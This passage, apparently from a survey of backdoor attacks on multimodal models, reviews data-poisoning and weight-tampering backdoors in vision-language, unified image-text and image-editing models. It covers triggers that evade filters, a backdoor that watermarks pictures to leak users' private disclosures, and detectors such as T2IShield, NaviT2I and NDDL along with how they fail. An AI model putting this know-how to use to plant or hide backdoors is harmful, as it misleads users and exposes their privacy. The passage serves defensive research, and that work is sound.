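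Shadowcast's poisoned data trains a model to write fluent, persuasive text that misleads, such as a description of junk food as healthy. This is harder to dismiss than a stray phrase, because the model may describe the food correctly and mislead only in its judgement. Liu and Zhang note that the attack works only on a small set of images fixed in advance, whereas BadVision's trigger works on any picture. If ordinary photographs of burgers are enough to activate Shadowcast, the trigger is the subject of the photograph, and the attack is as similar to Nightshade as to TrojVLM. Lyu, Yao and colleagues report a success rate of almost 100% for Shadowcast in their comparison, but they counted how often a fixed phrase appeared, so the figure doesn't measure persuasion.

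In Phantasia, the attacker chooses a question instead of an answer. When the trigger is present, the model ignores what the user asked and answers the attacker's question about the same picture:

M*(τ(x), user's question) ≈ M(x, hidden question)

In the main tests, the hidden question for question-answering tasks was which colours are most prominent in the image. For captioning, the hidden request was for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene.

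This gets past both filters. The answer is a normal sentence, so ONION-R found no odd words to remove in the tests. The answer also depends on the picture, so blending in other images changes it, as it would for a clean input. The attacker does have to choose the question carefully. If it is about sport, the model will tell most users that the picture shows no sport, which is again a fixed output. The form of the answer also matters, because STRIP-P reliably detected triggered images when the hidden question produced a two-word answer instead of a caption, but failed when the answer had the usual form for the task.

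To plant the backdoor, Tran and Nguyen first train one copy of the model to answer the hidden question correctly. They then train a second copy to give the same answers as the first, and attend to the same regions of the image, when it receives the user's question and a triggered image.

Phantasia's "attack success rate" measures how similar the model's answer is to the correct answer to the hidden question, not how often the attack succeeds. It was 20.4 for captions on Flickr8k and 55.2 for questions on VQAv2. A separate judge found that the model followed the hidden request in every triggered captioning case, but it found the same for the older attacks, including plain data poisoning, once the researchers had retrained them on this task. On OK-VQA, plain poisoning scored 72.7 and Phantasia 73.1. Most of the threat seems to come from using a hidden question rather than from the special training.

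A person would also notice the wrong answers in these tests fairly easily. Someone who asks what a man is holding and gets "red and blue" would know something is wrong, and software that checks whether an answer fits its question could presumably catch it too. Tran and Nguyen give a more worrying example, in which a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest. That answer would fit both the question and the scene. They offer this only as an illustration, and their experiments used ordinary captions and questions.

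### Patches, mismatches and physical objects

The trigger limits who can plant the backdoor and who can activate it. A patch of pixels is easy to add to an image file, and it worked for TrojVLM, whose attacker retrains the connector directly. It works less well for an attacker who can only supply part of the training data. Zhong and colleagues tested a white square in a fixed corner, and it activated the backdoor less than 3% of the time on all four models, even with 5 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. They suggest that the image encoder produces nearly the same vectors with and without such a small square, so the model has little to learn from.

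Their own trigger, a mismatch between question and picture, worked much better at the same poisoning rate. They made mismatches from existing question sets either by changing the question, for example from a blue bus to a red bus, or by keeping the question and recolouring or replacing the object in the picture. Three other vision-language models then checked whether the picture lacked the thing named in the question, and at least two had to agree. The target output was a single word such as "Bomb".

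The four models were LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. Mismatches made by changing the question succeeded more than 99% of the time, and those made by editing the picture succeeded between 91% and 99% of the time. These figures count a question as a success if any one of several mismatches produced the target, so five wrong colours that each worked half the time, independently of one another, would score 97%. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the stricter success rate for individual mismatches, which rose as they poisoned more of the data.

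The backdoor sometimes activates by mistake when the question and the picture agree. In the worst case, LLaVA produced the target for 6.8% of colour questions that matched their pictures, after training with 2 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. A user who asked 20 such questions would probably see the target at least once. In another test, adding more correct colour questions to the training data reduced false activations on LLaVA from over 4% to under 0.5%.

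The models had not learned to recognise contradictions in general. When Zhong and colleagues tested models with a colour backdoor on mismatched objects, and models with an object backdoor on mismatched colours, the target text appeared only 1% to 21% of the time. Switching between edited pictures and edited questions gave mixed results. At least 93% of mismatched questions about objects still activated a backdoor trained on pictures with replaced objects, but for colours the equivalent rate was as low as 40% on one dataset. A defender who found one kind of mismatch that activates a model would therefore have to test the others separately.

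A trigger can also be a concept that the picture already shows. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on classifiers built on CLIP. The attacker selects training pictures that contain a certain concept and gives them the target label. The attacker doesn't alter the pictures, so there is no suspicious patch to find. However, the attack assumes full control over training, and any photograph that happens to contain the concept will activate the backdoor.

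BadVLMDriver applies a similar idea to driving and uses a physical object as the trigger. An attacker who can place an object beside a road needs no access to the car's camera or software at the time of the attack. But the object has to trigger the backdoor at different distances, from different angles and in different light. These variations don't affect a pixel patch, because software adds it at the same size every time.

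Tran and Nguyen list BadVLMDriver's trigger as a physical object, but this doesn't show how well it works on a road. Photographing the real object would be a much stronger test than pasting it into photographs, and driving past it would be stronger still. The results above for BadVision, TrojVLM, VLOOD, Phantasia and the mismatch trigger all come from stored images and questions that researchers edited with software, not from a real object in front of a camera or from a driving simulator. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could set off a colour backdoor by putting a filter over a robot's camera, but they did not try it.

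Phantasia's trigger raises the opposite problem. Tran and Nguyen chose faint random noise because cameras produce similar noise in poor light. They see this as an advantage, since the backdoor could activate without anyone altering the image. If it does, the model will also answer the wrong question for people who take ordinary photographs at night, and some of them will report it.

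## Backdoors that control image and text together

All the attacks on vision-language models above start from an image given to the model. A unified autoregressive model can generate the image itself and then write about it, because one transformer generates both image and text tokens in a single sequence. A backdoor that alters the image can therefore also steer the text that follows.

Such a model needs pictures in the form of tokens. A separate network divides each picture into a grid and replaces every cell with an entry from a fixed codebook, much as a tokenizer replaces pieces of text with numbers. The transformer then predicts the sequence one token at a time:

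P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything earlier in the sequence, whether words or parts of a picture. A unified model keeps the finished picture in its context while it writes its reply, so the picture can affect the text, whereas Stable Diffusion outputs the picture and doesn't use it again.

### From a word to a picture to a link

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, use this property in an attack called ToBAC. Suppose the trigger is "freedom" and a user asks for a picture of a bus shelter with a freedom poster. The tampered model draws the shelter with an anarchy symbol on the poster, then adds a few sentences against imposed authority and a link to a website.

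Training teaches the model two associations. Prompts with "freedom" lead to pictures of the symbol, and pictures of the symbol lead to the attacker's text. No training example has to connect the word directly with the text, because the model's own picture supplies the missing step. The chance of getting both is

P(both) = P(symbol in picture) × P(text | symbol in picture)

In one test, 59.4% of the triggered pictures showed the symbol, and the text followed in about 96% of those cases, so both appeared 57.2% of the time.

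An attacker who can only contribute training data needs pictures of the target. Braun and colleagues used an image editor to blend a logo or symbol into ordinary scenes, much as in the Silent Branding attack. They used each picture in two training pairs, once as the output for a triggered prompt and once as an input with the attacker's text as the output.

With access to the weights, the attacker can do without outside pictures. As in the text-encoder attack, a student learns from a frozen teacher. The teacher receives "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster", while the student receives "a bus shelter with a tasty poster". In simplified form, the loss for the first association is

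L(hook) = average over image tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is zero when both copies give every possible next token the same probability. The loss for the second association is

L(link) = −λ log P(attacker's text | tampered picture) − (1 − λ) log P(ordinary text | ordinary picture)

where λ balances the attack against normal behaviour. (The hook loss also uses clean prompts for this purpose.)

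The teacher model has to generate the target at least some of the time. LIQUID, one of the tested models, showed McDonald's branding in only 25% of pictures when the prompt named the company. A student trained with this weak teacher still showed the branding in 46% of pictures when the prompt contained "tasty".

### Results on LIQUID and JanusPro

Braun and colleagues first tested only the image half of the data-poisoning attack on LIQUID and JanusPro, two open models with about 7 billion weights each. The fine-tuning set of 10,000 samples included 100 poisoned ones. Gemini 2.5 detected the target in 34% to 70% of triggered images from LIQUID and 40% to 86% of those from JanusPro. Across the image-only tests, homoglyphs worked only slightly better than ordinary words (58% against 53%).

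People also gave 48,000 ratings of the pictures from these tests. Braun and colleagues counted a picture as a success only if the rater chose "Yes, clearly". The human and automatic success rates were correlated (r = 0.88), but some differed widely. When "proud" was supposed to produce a rainbow flag on JanusPro, the success rate was 86% by Gemini's ratings and 67% by human ratings. The rater saw no flag in 26% of the pictures, so Gemini must have classed at least 12% of all the pictures as successes when the rater saw no flag.

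Each human-evaluation figure also seems to come from one person. The main text reports an average of two ratings per picture, but according to an appendix, a single rater judged each set of 2,000 pictures, and the 24 sets account for all 48,000 ratings.

The next table covers the full attack, and Gemini again judged the pictures. A text counts as a success if it contains a chosen keyword, such as the link. None of the clean prompts produced the target.

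| Attacker's access | Trigger and target | LIQUID: picture / text / both | JanusPro: picture / text / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | "proud", rainbow flag | 58.8% / 79.2% / 48.4% | 91.0% / 98.9% / 90.3% |
| Training data | "freedom", anarchy symbol | 59.4% / 94.8% / 57.2% | 78.9% / 99.8% / 78.8% |
| Training data | "smart", pear logo | 32.8% / 69.6% / 28.3% | 21.7% / 32.4% / 20.3% |
| Weights | "proud", rainbow flag | 58.2% / 93.4% / 57.8% | 41.3% / 88.2% / 35.0% |
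| Weights | "cool", smoking | 68.4% / 78.2% / 65.1% | 45.3% / 69.6% / 39.4% |
| Weights | "tasty", McDonald's | 45.8% / 82.6% / 43.3% | 48.9% / 78.3% / 41.1% |

Access to the weights did not always help the attacker. For the rainbow flag, the only target tested in both versions of the attack, JanusPro was more vulnerable to poisoned data than to the version that used the weights. The trigger's meaning mattered little. In a further test on LIQUID, the trigger "pillow" produced smoking scenes with matching text 66% of the time, about as often as "tobacco" did.

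The text appears more often than the picture in every row. For "freedom" on LIQUID, about 38% of triggered prompts produced the attacker's text beside a picture in which Gemini found no anarchy symbol. Braun and colleagues suggest that faint traces of the symbol are enough to set off the text. But the user would see an ordinary poster followed by an unexplained link, which is hardly covert. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could also catch a fixed link.

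They argue that a picture and a text with the same message are more convincing together than either alone. This is plausible, but their raters saw only pictures and judged only whether the target was visible, so the study doesn't test it.

The second association also works without the trigger word. In tests by Braun and colleagues, the poisoned JanusPro produced the attacker's text for 84% of 300 outside images containing the anarchy symbol. Someone who uploads a photograph of graffiti could therefore activate the backdoor by accident. A tester could also look for the backdoor without guessing the word, by showing a suspect model pictures of many logos and symbols and checking for odd replies.

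Success also depends on how long the developer trains the model, which an outsider who supplies only data can't control. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the combined attack on LIQUID never worked after the shorter of two training runs, but worked 37% of the time after the other, which was five times as long. Poisoning 5% of the data raised success in the shorter run to 72%, but the target then also appeared for 3.6% of clean prompts.

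### Why the picture has to come in between

Braun and colleagues tried teaching the model to produce the text whenever the prompt contains the trigger, which might seem simpler. They also tried linking the text to arbitrary pictures. The table shows the results for "proud" and the rainbow flag with poisoned data.

| What the text follows in training | LIQUID: both | LIQUID: clean prompts affected | JanusPro: both | JanusPro: clean prompts affected |
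|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger word | 14.8% | 0% | 22.7% | 0% |
| An arbitrary picture | 36.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% | 13.3% |
| The tampered picture | 48.4% | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |

The direct link does badly because the text comes straight after the trigger in training but not in use. In use, the model first generates a picture of about a thousand tokens, and the trigger's influence has weakened by the time the text begins. The tampered picture comes immediately before the text in both training and use.

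Linking the text to arbitrary pictures avoids this mismatch but makes the model produce the target without the trigger. In the weight-access version on JanusPro, this method succeeded more often than the chain (42% against 35%), but it affected 21% of clean prompts, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would still choose the chain.

The chain doesn't form in every model. In the weight-access version, Anole, a unified model derived from Meta's Chameleon, produced the rainbow flag for 16.2% of triggered prompts and the text for 16.4%. It produced both for 2.8%, close to the 2.7% expected by chance if the two were unrelated. The model had apparently learned both associations without connecting them.

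### Training pairs in both directions

The chain gives developers a way to disrupt the attack. A captioned picture can train a unified model to generate the picture from the caption or the caption from the picture. Many developers use separate data for the two tasks, while others use the same picture-caption pairs for both. LIQUID's developers reversed about 20% of their pairs.

Reversing the poisoned pairs gives the model conflicting examples. The picture of the bus shelter leads to the attacker's text in some and to the original prompt, a harmless description of a poster, in others. When Braun and colleagues trained LIQUID on poisoned data with both directions equally likely, joint success fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for "freedom", from 48.4% to zero for "proud" and from 28.3% to 7.8% for "smart". Picture quality fell slightly, with FID rising by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

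The size of the drop is a little puzzling. If two texts compete equally for the same picture, one might expect the attacker's text about half the time. Braun and colleagues report only joint success, which doesn't show whether the reversed training also weakened the picture half of the backdoor or left it almost intact. They say the method doesn't eliminate backdoors in a single type of output, so the anarchy symbol could still appear without the link.

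The defence also assumes an honest developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data. It can't help someone who downloads a model with tampered weights, since the attacker controlled the training. Braun and colleagues tested the defence only on LIQUID, and not against an attacker who expects it and uses different pictures for the two associations.

### Two triggers that become one

An attacker can also put a trigger in both the image and the text input. *TrojanEdit* (2024) applied this to image-editing models, which take a picture and a written instruction. Attacks on diffusion models at the time used either an image trigger or a text trigger. But adding a second trigger may not strengthen the attack. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *When One Modality Rules Them All* that the model may ignore one of the two, which they call backdoor modality collapse.

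They tested InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on Stable Diffusion, with three pairs of triggers. One pair was a stop sign stamped on the photograph and "latte coffee" in the text. For each combination of triggers, they measured

v = cos(output, target) − cos(output, clean reference)

using CLIP embeddings, so v is high when the output looks like the attacker's target. Their first measure, Trigger Modality Attribution, divides the credit between the triggers. The image trigger's share is

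½[v(image) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(text)]

which averages what it adds by itself and what it adds when the text trigger is already there. The text trigger's share has the same form. The other measure, Cross-Trigger Interaction, applies the earlier test for two-word triggers to these scores: v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither).

Suppose v is −0.5 with neither trigger, −0.4 with the image trigger, 0.5 with the text trigger and 0.5 with both. The image's share is 0.05, the text's share is 0.95, and the interaction is −0.1.

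The real results were similar. Across 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning methods, the text's share was between 0.74 and 1.00, and the image's was between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction was always negative, between −0.006 and −0.22.

Wang and colleagues interpret the negative values as redundancy or interference. Redundancy alone can explain most of them. For one model that paired eyeglasses with the word "anonymous", the two measures together imply that the glasses raised v by 0.21 alone but by only 0.01 when the word was present. The word already produced the target, so the glasses could add little.

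Some models saw poisoned samples only with both triggers together. Their training didn't penalise responding to the text alone, so they could learn just the easier text trigger. Naseh and colleagues included clean samples with only one trigger word to prevent this. More surprisingly, the image trigger also did little in models whose training included samples with that trigger alone. It could work in models trained without a text trigger, where it succeeded between 61% and 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers in models trained without an image trigger. Wang and colleagues suspect that text gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the model gains little from learning the image trigger as well.

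These results come from one editing model and one set of face photographs. On clean inputs, the model had to reproduce the photograph unchanged, which isn't typical editing and may have affected how it treated patches in the picture. The results are still a good reason to test each trigger separately before describing a backdoor as multimodal, because a backdoor meant to require both triggers may be one that anyone can activate by typing "latte coffee" alone.

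### Pictures that reveal an earlier conversation

The shared context can also carry private information from a chat into a picture. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, planted backdoors in BAGEL and OmniGen2, two unified models that keep the chat in context but generate images by diffusion. The trigger is a personal disclosure, such as "I am pregnant". If the user later asks for an unrelated picture in the same chat, the model adds an invisible watermark to it. Anyone who has the attacker's decoder and finds the picture online can tell that the subject came up in the chat.

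The watermark contains only a code for one topic, not the user's words. But the attack works even if the user runs the model on a private computer, because the user publishes the picture. It can also work when the user discloses the topic in words that were absent from training. In one example, training included "I am expecting", and the test used a remark about an approaching due date.

Across 13 disclosures, the decoder detected 70.0% of marked pictures on average, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. For the depression disclosure on OmniGen2, it detected every marked picture. Placing up to three unrelated exchanges between the disclosure and the picture made little difference on that model. The mark usually survived resizing and compression.

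If disclosures were rare, most of the attacker's flags would be false alarms, the same problem a defender has when triggers are rare. At the average rates, if one picture in 1,000 followed a disclosure, only about one flag in 15 would be correct. A flag would therefore be poor evidence about any one person, though an attacker might not care.

Braun and colleagues had little success spotting the marked pictures without the decoder. Classifiers trained on general image statistics had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.79. The attack requires access to the weights, and no one has tested whether poisoned data alone could produce it. Braun and colleagues advise users to start a new chat after discussing anything sensitive, so that the disclosure isn't in the context when the model generates the picture.

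## Detecting a trigger while the model is in use

Starting a new chat protects one user from one kind of backdoor. The operator of a suspect model can do more by checking each prompt as it arrives and refusing or changing any that seem to contain a trigger. This doesn't change the weights, so it suits people who download models they couldn't afford to retrain. They usually have some clean prompts for comparison, but they don't know the trigger, the target, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

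### Attention maps that become alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, proposed what they believe was the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image models. It checks whether the attention maps of all the words have become similar, which, as described earlier, happens when a trigger controls the image. The defender must be able to read the model's internal values while it runs (white-box access).

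T2IShield includes two tests. The simpler one averages each token's cross-attention map over 50 denoising steps and calculates F, the average distance of the maps from their mean. A prompt with F below 2.5 counts as triggered. The covariance test keeps more of the maps' structure. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and calculates a matrix of how those numbers vary together across the tokens. A linear classifier then labels the matrix as clean or triggered. Wang and colleagues set the threshold and trained the classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, then tested both methods on new triggers from the same two attacks.

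| Attack | Simple test: precision / recall | Covariance test: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters (Struppek and colleagues) | 92.5% / 97.8% | 96.6% / 85.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 66.1% / 95.8% | 80.2% / 95.0% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flags. Half of all the test prompts were clean. If the same was true for each attack, the simple test must have flagged about half of the clean prompts given to the VillanDiffusion models.

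The covariance test needs examples of triggered prompts, which someone facing an unknown attack doesn't have. When Wang and colleagues trained it on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught only 67.6% of the prompts with look-alike letters. Both tests take about 10 milliseconds, but they can't give a result until denoising has finished.

After flagging a prompt, T2IShield searches for the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt. It generates a picture from one half and, if necessary, from the other, and uses CLIP to compare each with the original picture. If the similarity is above 0.85 for one half, the search continues in that half until a single token remains. If neither half reaches that level, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search had an F1 score of 0.86 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) and took about 39 seconds per prompt. It could wrongly dismiss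 a prompt with a two-word trigger such as "beautiful cat", because a cut between the words would leave neither half with the whole trigger.

The last step edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%. The repaired pictures had a similarity of 0.85 to pictures from the same prompts without the trigger, up from 0.52 before the repair. UCE, which changes the cross-attention layers, left the success rate at 20% and the similarity at 0.53, so it often stopped the attack but ruined the picture. It didn't stop the attack for the triggers "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko".

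Erasing a strange letter doesn't affect what the user can draw, but erasing "coffee" presumably leaves the model unable to draw coffee. A comparison with pictures from prompts without that word wouldn't reveal the loss. The repair also doesn't correct the semantic drift that Chen and Zhu measured in prompts near the target.

Detection by attention maps works only if the trigger dominates the other words in the prompt. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a Textual Inversion backdoor that makes the model draw a dog for "beautiful car", and found that the words' attention maps stayed distinct. The dog probably replaces the car in the scene while the other words still affect their own parts of the image.

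### Pictures that barely change

UFID needs no access to the model's internals, so it can also check a model behind an online service. It makes slightly altered versions of the prompt, generates four pictures, and measures how similar each pair is. Changes in wording normally change the picture somewhat, but a trigger that dictates the whole picture keeps producing the same one. UFID therefore flags the prompt if the overall similarity exceeds a threshold set with clean prompts.

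This method has the same weakness as T2IShield. Zhai, Li and colleagues call the shared assumption "trigger dominance" in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. If the backdoor only adds a patch or swaps one object, the other words still shape the rest of the picture, so the four pictures vary as they would for a clean prompt. A clean prompt for something with a fixed appearance, such as a famous painting, might be wrongly flagged because its pictures vary too little.

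UFID is also slow because it has to generate four complete pictures for every prompt, which took 33 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Zhai and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 3.5, small edits to the prompt changed the pictures so much that UFID did no better than guessing, even against a trigger that replaces the whole prompt.

### A word with too much effect

Zhai, who had earlier led the work on the attack BadT2I, and his colleagues proposed a detector in 2025 that doesn't assume trigger dominance. NaviT2I measures how much each word affects the activations, which are the values that the neurons of the denoising network produce. It leaves out stopwords such as "a" and "the". For every other word, it replaces the word with a blank padding token, runs the first denoising step again from the same noise, and calculates

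V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖

Here c is the prompt, c_k is the prompt without word k, and T is the text encoder. δ is the average change in each layer's activations, added up over the layers. Removing an important word always changes the activations a lot, so the formula divides δ by the change in the prompt's embedding. The score of the whole prompt is the largest V divided by the average V, leaving roughly the top quarter out of the average.

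Suppose the values are 1.0 for "dog", 1.2 for "beach", 0.8 for "sunset" and 6.0 for a trigger. The three ordinary values average 1.0, so the score is 6.0 / 1.0 = 6. Without the trigger, the largest value is 1.2 and the other two average 0.9, so the score is about 1.3.

The first denoising step is enough because the prompt has the most influence when the latent is still almost pure noise. When Zhai and colleagues switched prompts during generation, the final picture followed the first prompt, whether or not it contained the trigger, even when the second prompt ran for more of the 50 steps. Ordinary captions contain about six words worth testing, so the detector runs about seven denoising steps in total and takes 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for T2IShield.

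They compared the three detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives AUROCs, with the covariance test representing T2IShield.

| Backdoor | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture (VillanDiffusion, "kitty") | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| Whole prompt replaced (look-alike letter) | 0.729 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Style changed (look-alike letter) | 0.691 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| Added patch (BadT2I, invisible character) | 0.476 | 0.621 | 0.970 |
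| Added patch (BadT2I, whole sentence) | 0.624 | 0.707 | 0.897 |
| Replaced object (EvilEdit) | 0.427 | 0.578 | 0.855 |

The two older detectors get worse as the backdoor changes less of the picture. NaviT2I gets worse too, but much less.

The method sets its threshold at the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If those scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the threshold and cause false alarms.

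### Stretching the attention weights

NaviT2I tests one word at a time, which doesn't suit Zhang and colleagues' sentence-pattern trigger. Removing almost any word breaks the pattern, so no single word stands out. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.549 for NaviT2I against this attack. T2IShield's covariance test scored 0.055, meaning that triggered prompts nearly always looked cleaner than clean ones. A defender who knew about the attack could detect it by reversing this test's verdicts.

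Their own detector, SET, disturbs the model and measures its response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

softmax(λQKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose "boat" leads "lake" by 1 in the scores for some region, which gives "boat" 73% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by a factor λ of 0.2 lowers this to 55%, and a λ of 7 raises it to 99.9%. A trigger that leads by 5 already has 99.3% of the weight, so a λ of 7 has almost no effect, while a λ of 0.2 cuts its share to 73%. In this example, the clean prompt's weights change more under the large factor and the triggered prompt's change more under the small one. Li and colleagues found that the direction of this difference in real backdoors depends on the attack.

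SET tries five factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps, and records how far the outputs of selected cross-attention layers move. A small network turns these measurements into a point z. The defender trains it on clean prompts alone, by minimising

R² + (1/νN) Σ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

where c is the centre of the clean points, R is the radius of a sphere around it, N is the number of clean prompts, and ν sets how many of them may fall outside. The first term shrinks the sphere and the second penalises clean prompts that it excludes. Any new prompt outside the sphere counts as triggered.

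SET's AUROC averaged 0.951 over five attacks, compared with 0.860 for the best older detector. On the sentence-pattern attack, its AUROC was 0.929 but its accuracy was only 64.9%. The scores rank the prompts well, but the learned radius puts the boundary in the wrong place.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. The AUROC was 0.951 with 1,000 clean training prompts, but 0.618 with 800, 0.445 with 1,200 and 0.701 with 1,500. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the sphere too large. That might explain a modest drop, but it hardly explains why the detector does worse than chance with 1,200 prompts and then improves again with 1,500. The default settings may happen to suit these five attacks. A defender has no triggered prompts to tune with, so they couldn't tell which settings to use.

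### Departures from normal denoising

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* presents NDDL, a detector that learns how clean generations develop and flags any that develop differently, instead of searching for signs of a backdoor. It needs white-box access to the suspect model and a set of clean prompts to run through it.

At each step, NDDL summarises the attention maps, the latent and the noise estimate in a vector r. The entries describe such things as how concentrated the attention is, how strong each channel of the latent is, and how fast the latent and the noise estimate are changing. A small network learns to predict the next vector from the current one and the step number. The error at step t is

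E_t = (1/d)‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂ is the prediction and d is the number of entries. NDDL averages the errors over short windows, five steps long in the main tests, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Suppose the error is 1 at most of 50 steps but 6 at five consecutive ones. The average over the whole generation is only 1.5, whereas the worst window scores 6.

The study also proves that a triggered prompt can always be distinguished from a clean one if ‖δ‖ > 2η, where δ is the shift that a backdoor causes at one step and η is the largest distance between the network's prediction and normal behaviour. This is because the distance between prediction and result is at most η for a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one. A backdoor that makes many small shifts might therefore stay within the normal error at each step.

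Against BadT2I, detection accuracy was 99.0% using the attention maps, the latent and the noise estimate together, compared with 63.5% using only the attention maps, 59.5% using only the latent and 58.7% using only the noise estimate.

NDDL works best in the middle of the denoising process, while NaviT2I and SET use the beginning. NaviT2I can measure a very small difference because it runs the same prompt with and without a word, from identical noise. NDDL observes a single generation and can compare it only to a prediction, so the difference probably has to grow before NDDL can detect it.

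NDDL finds the trigger by replacing each word in turn with several words that mean little, such as "the" and "with", and measuring how far the score falls. It found exactly the right tokens in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% with the trigger "I like this photo." The corresponding figures were 96.8% and 81.5% for NaviT2I, and 86.8% and 73.8% for T2IShield. The search takes a lot of compute, since a ten-word prompt with nine substitutes per word requires 90 further runs.

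NDDL is trained on the suspect model's own output, so it can learn a backdoor's effect as normal. This would happen if the trigger were a common word that appeared in some of the supposedly clean prompts. It would always happen with a planted bias that needs no trigger.

### How the detectors compare

The same study tested NDDL against four earlier detectors. One of them, STEDF by Pan and colleagues, looks for traces of a backdoor concentrated in certain weights and at certain time steps. NDDL's developers ran the tests themselves, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

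| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Look-alike letter | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

NDDL and STEDF are nearly equal except on STEBA, the attack that concentrates on the most important time steps. The gap on STEBA was wider on Stable Diffusion XL, at 97.2% versus 83.3%.

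Newer model designs are harder to check. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is transformer-based, NDDL classified 91.2% of prompts correctly when the trigger was the look-alike letter, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID. Zhai and colleagues say that T2IShield can't be used on this model because it needs the attention maps of the older kind of network. NDDL reached 92.3% on PixArt-α, another transformer.

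The ranking may hold up better than the numbers. Three studies have now tested the same detectors on EvilEdit, and their accuracy figures are far apart:

| Detector | Zhai and colleagues | Li and colleagues | NDDL's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 47.2% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| T2IShield | 50.8% | 49.7% | 85.3% |
| NaviT2I | 71.7% | 61.2% | 94.8% |

The NDDL study took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator, while the others used COCO captions. Wang and colleagues developed T2IShield with DiffusionDB prompts, so it may work better on them. But the choice of prompts can't explain all the differences in the results. Zhai and colleagues measured 53.4% for T2IShield's covariance test against BadT2I with a one-token trigger, and Li and colleagues measured 97.0% against BadT2I, although both used COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The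 way each group trained the backdoors and set up the detectors probably matters as much as the choice of detector.

### Rewriting every prompt

A defender can also change every prompt slightly, without deciding which ones are suspicious, to try to disable any trigger. In 2024, Chew and colleagues replaced look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters, swapped some words for synonyms or translations, and added small spelling mistakes. When "beautiful car" was changed to "beautful car", for instance, the model drew a car again.

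Chew and colleagues altered the text of prompts before generating images, which cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero for look-alike letters and for Textual Inversion, and from about 100% to 28% and 30% for two VillanDiffusion triggers. FID didn't get worse. But they chose different settings for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. Random spelling changes can also turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan". When the same group later tried the method on an EvilEdit backdoor, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, and the FID was 85.1.

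Ordinary paraphrasing is even less effective. Replacing every word with a synonym left that attack's success rate at 100%, and simply asking a language model to paraphrase the prompt left it at 99%. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a backdoor also affects phrases close in meaning to the trigger. In one of their examples, both the trigger "beautiful cat" and the phrase "pretty neko" produce a zebra.

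PEPPER has a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the prompt so that it means something different but describes a similar picture. For example, "latte coffee" becomes "beige beverage". The model also adds details, because some backdoors weaken in long prompts. The defender needs no access to the image generator. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did the rewriting about as well as GPT-4.1.

The next table compares PEPPER with T2IShield on 100 longer captions. GPT-4o judged whether the attack succeeded.

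| Attack and trigger | Success with T2IShield | Success with PEPPER | FID with T2IShield | FID with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | 19% | 0% | 22.8 | 31.8 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 48% | 0% | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 34% | 3% | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95% | 73% | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 4% | 5% | 22.8 | 32.1 |

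PEPPER is clearly better in the first three rows. It mostly fails against "latte coffee", even though the PEPPER paper uses that phrase as an example of a useful rewrite. The EvilEdit row doesn't support either defence, because Chew and colleagues found that this attack didn't work on long captions even without a defence.

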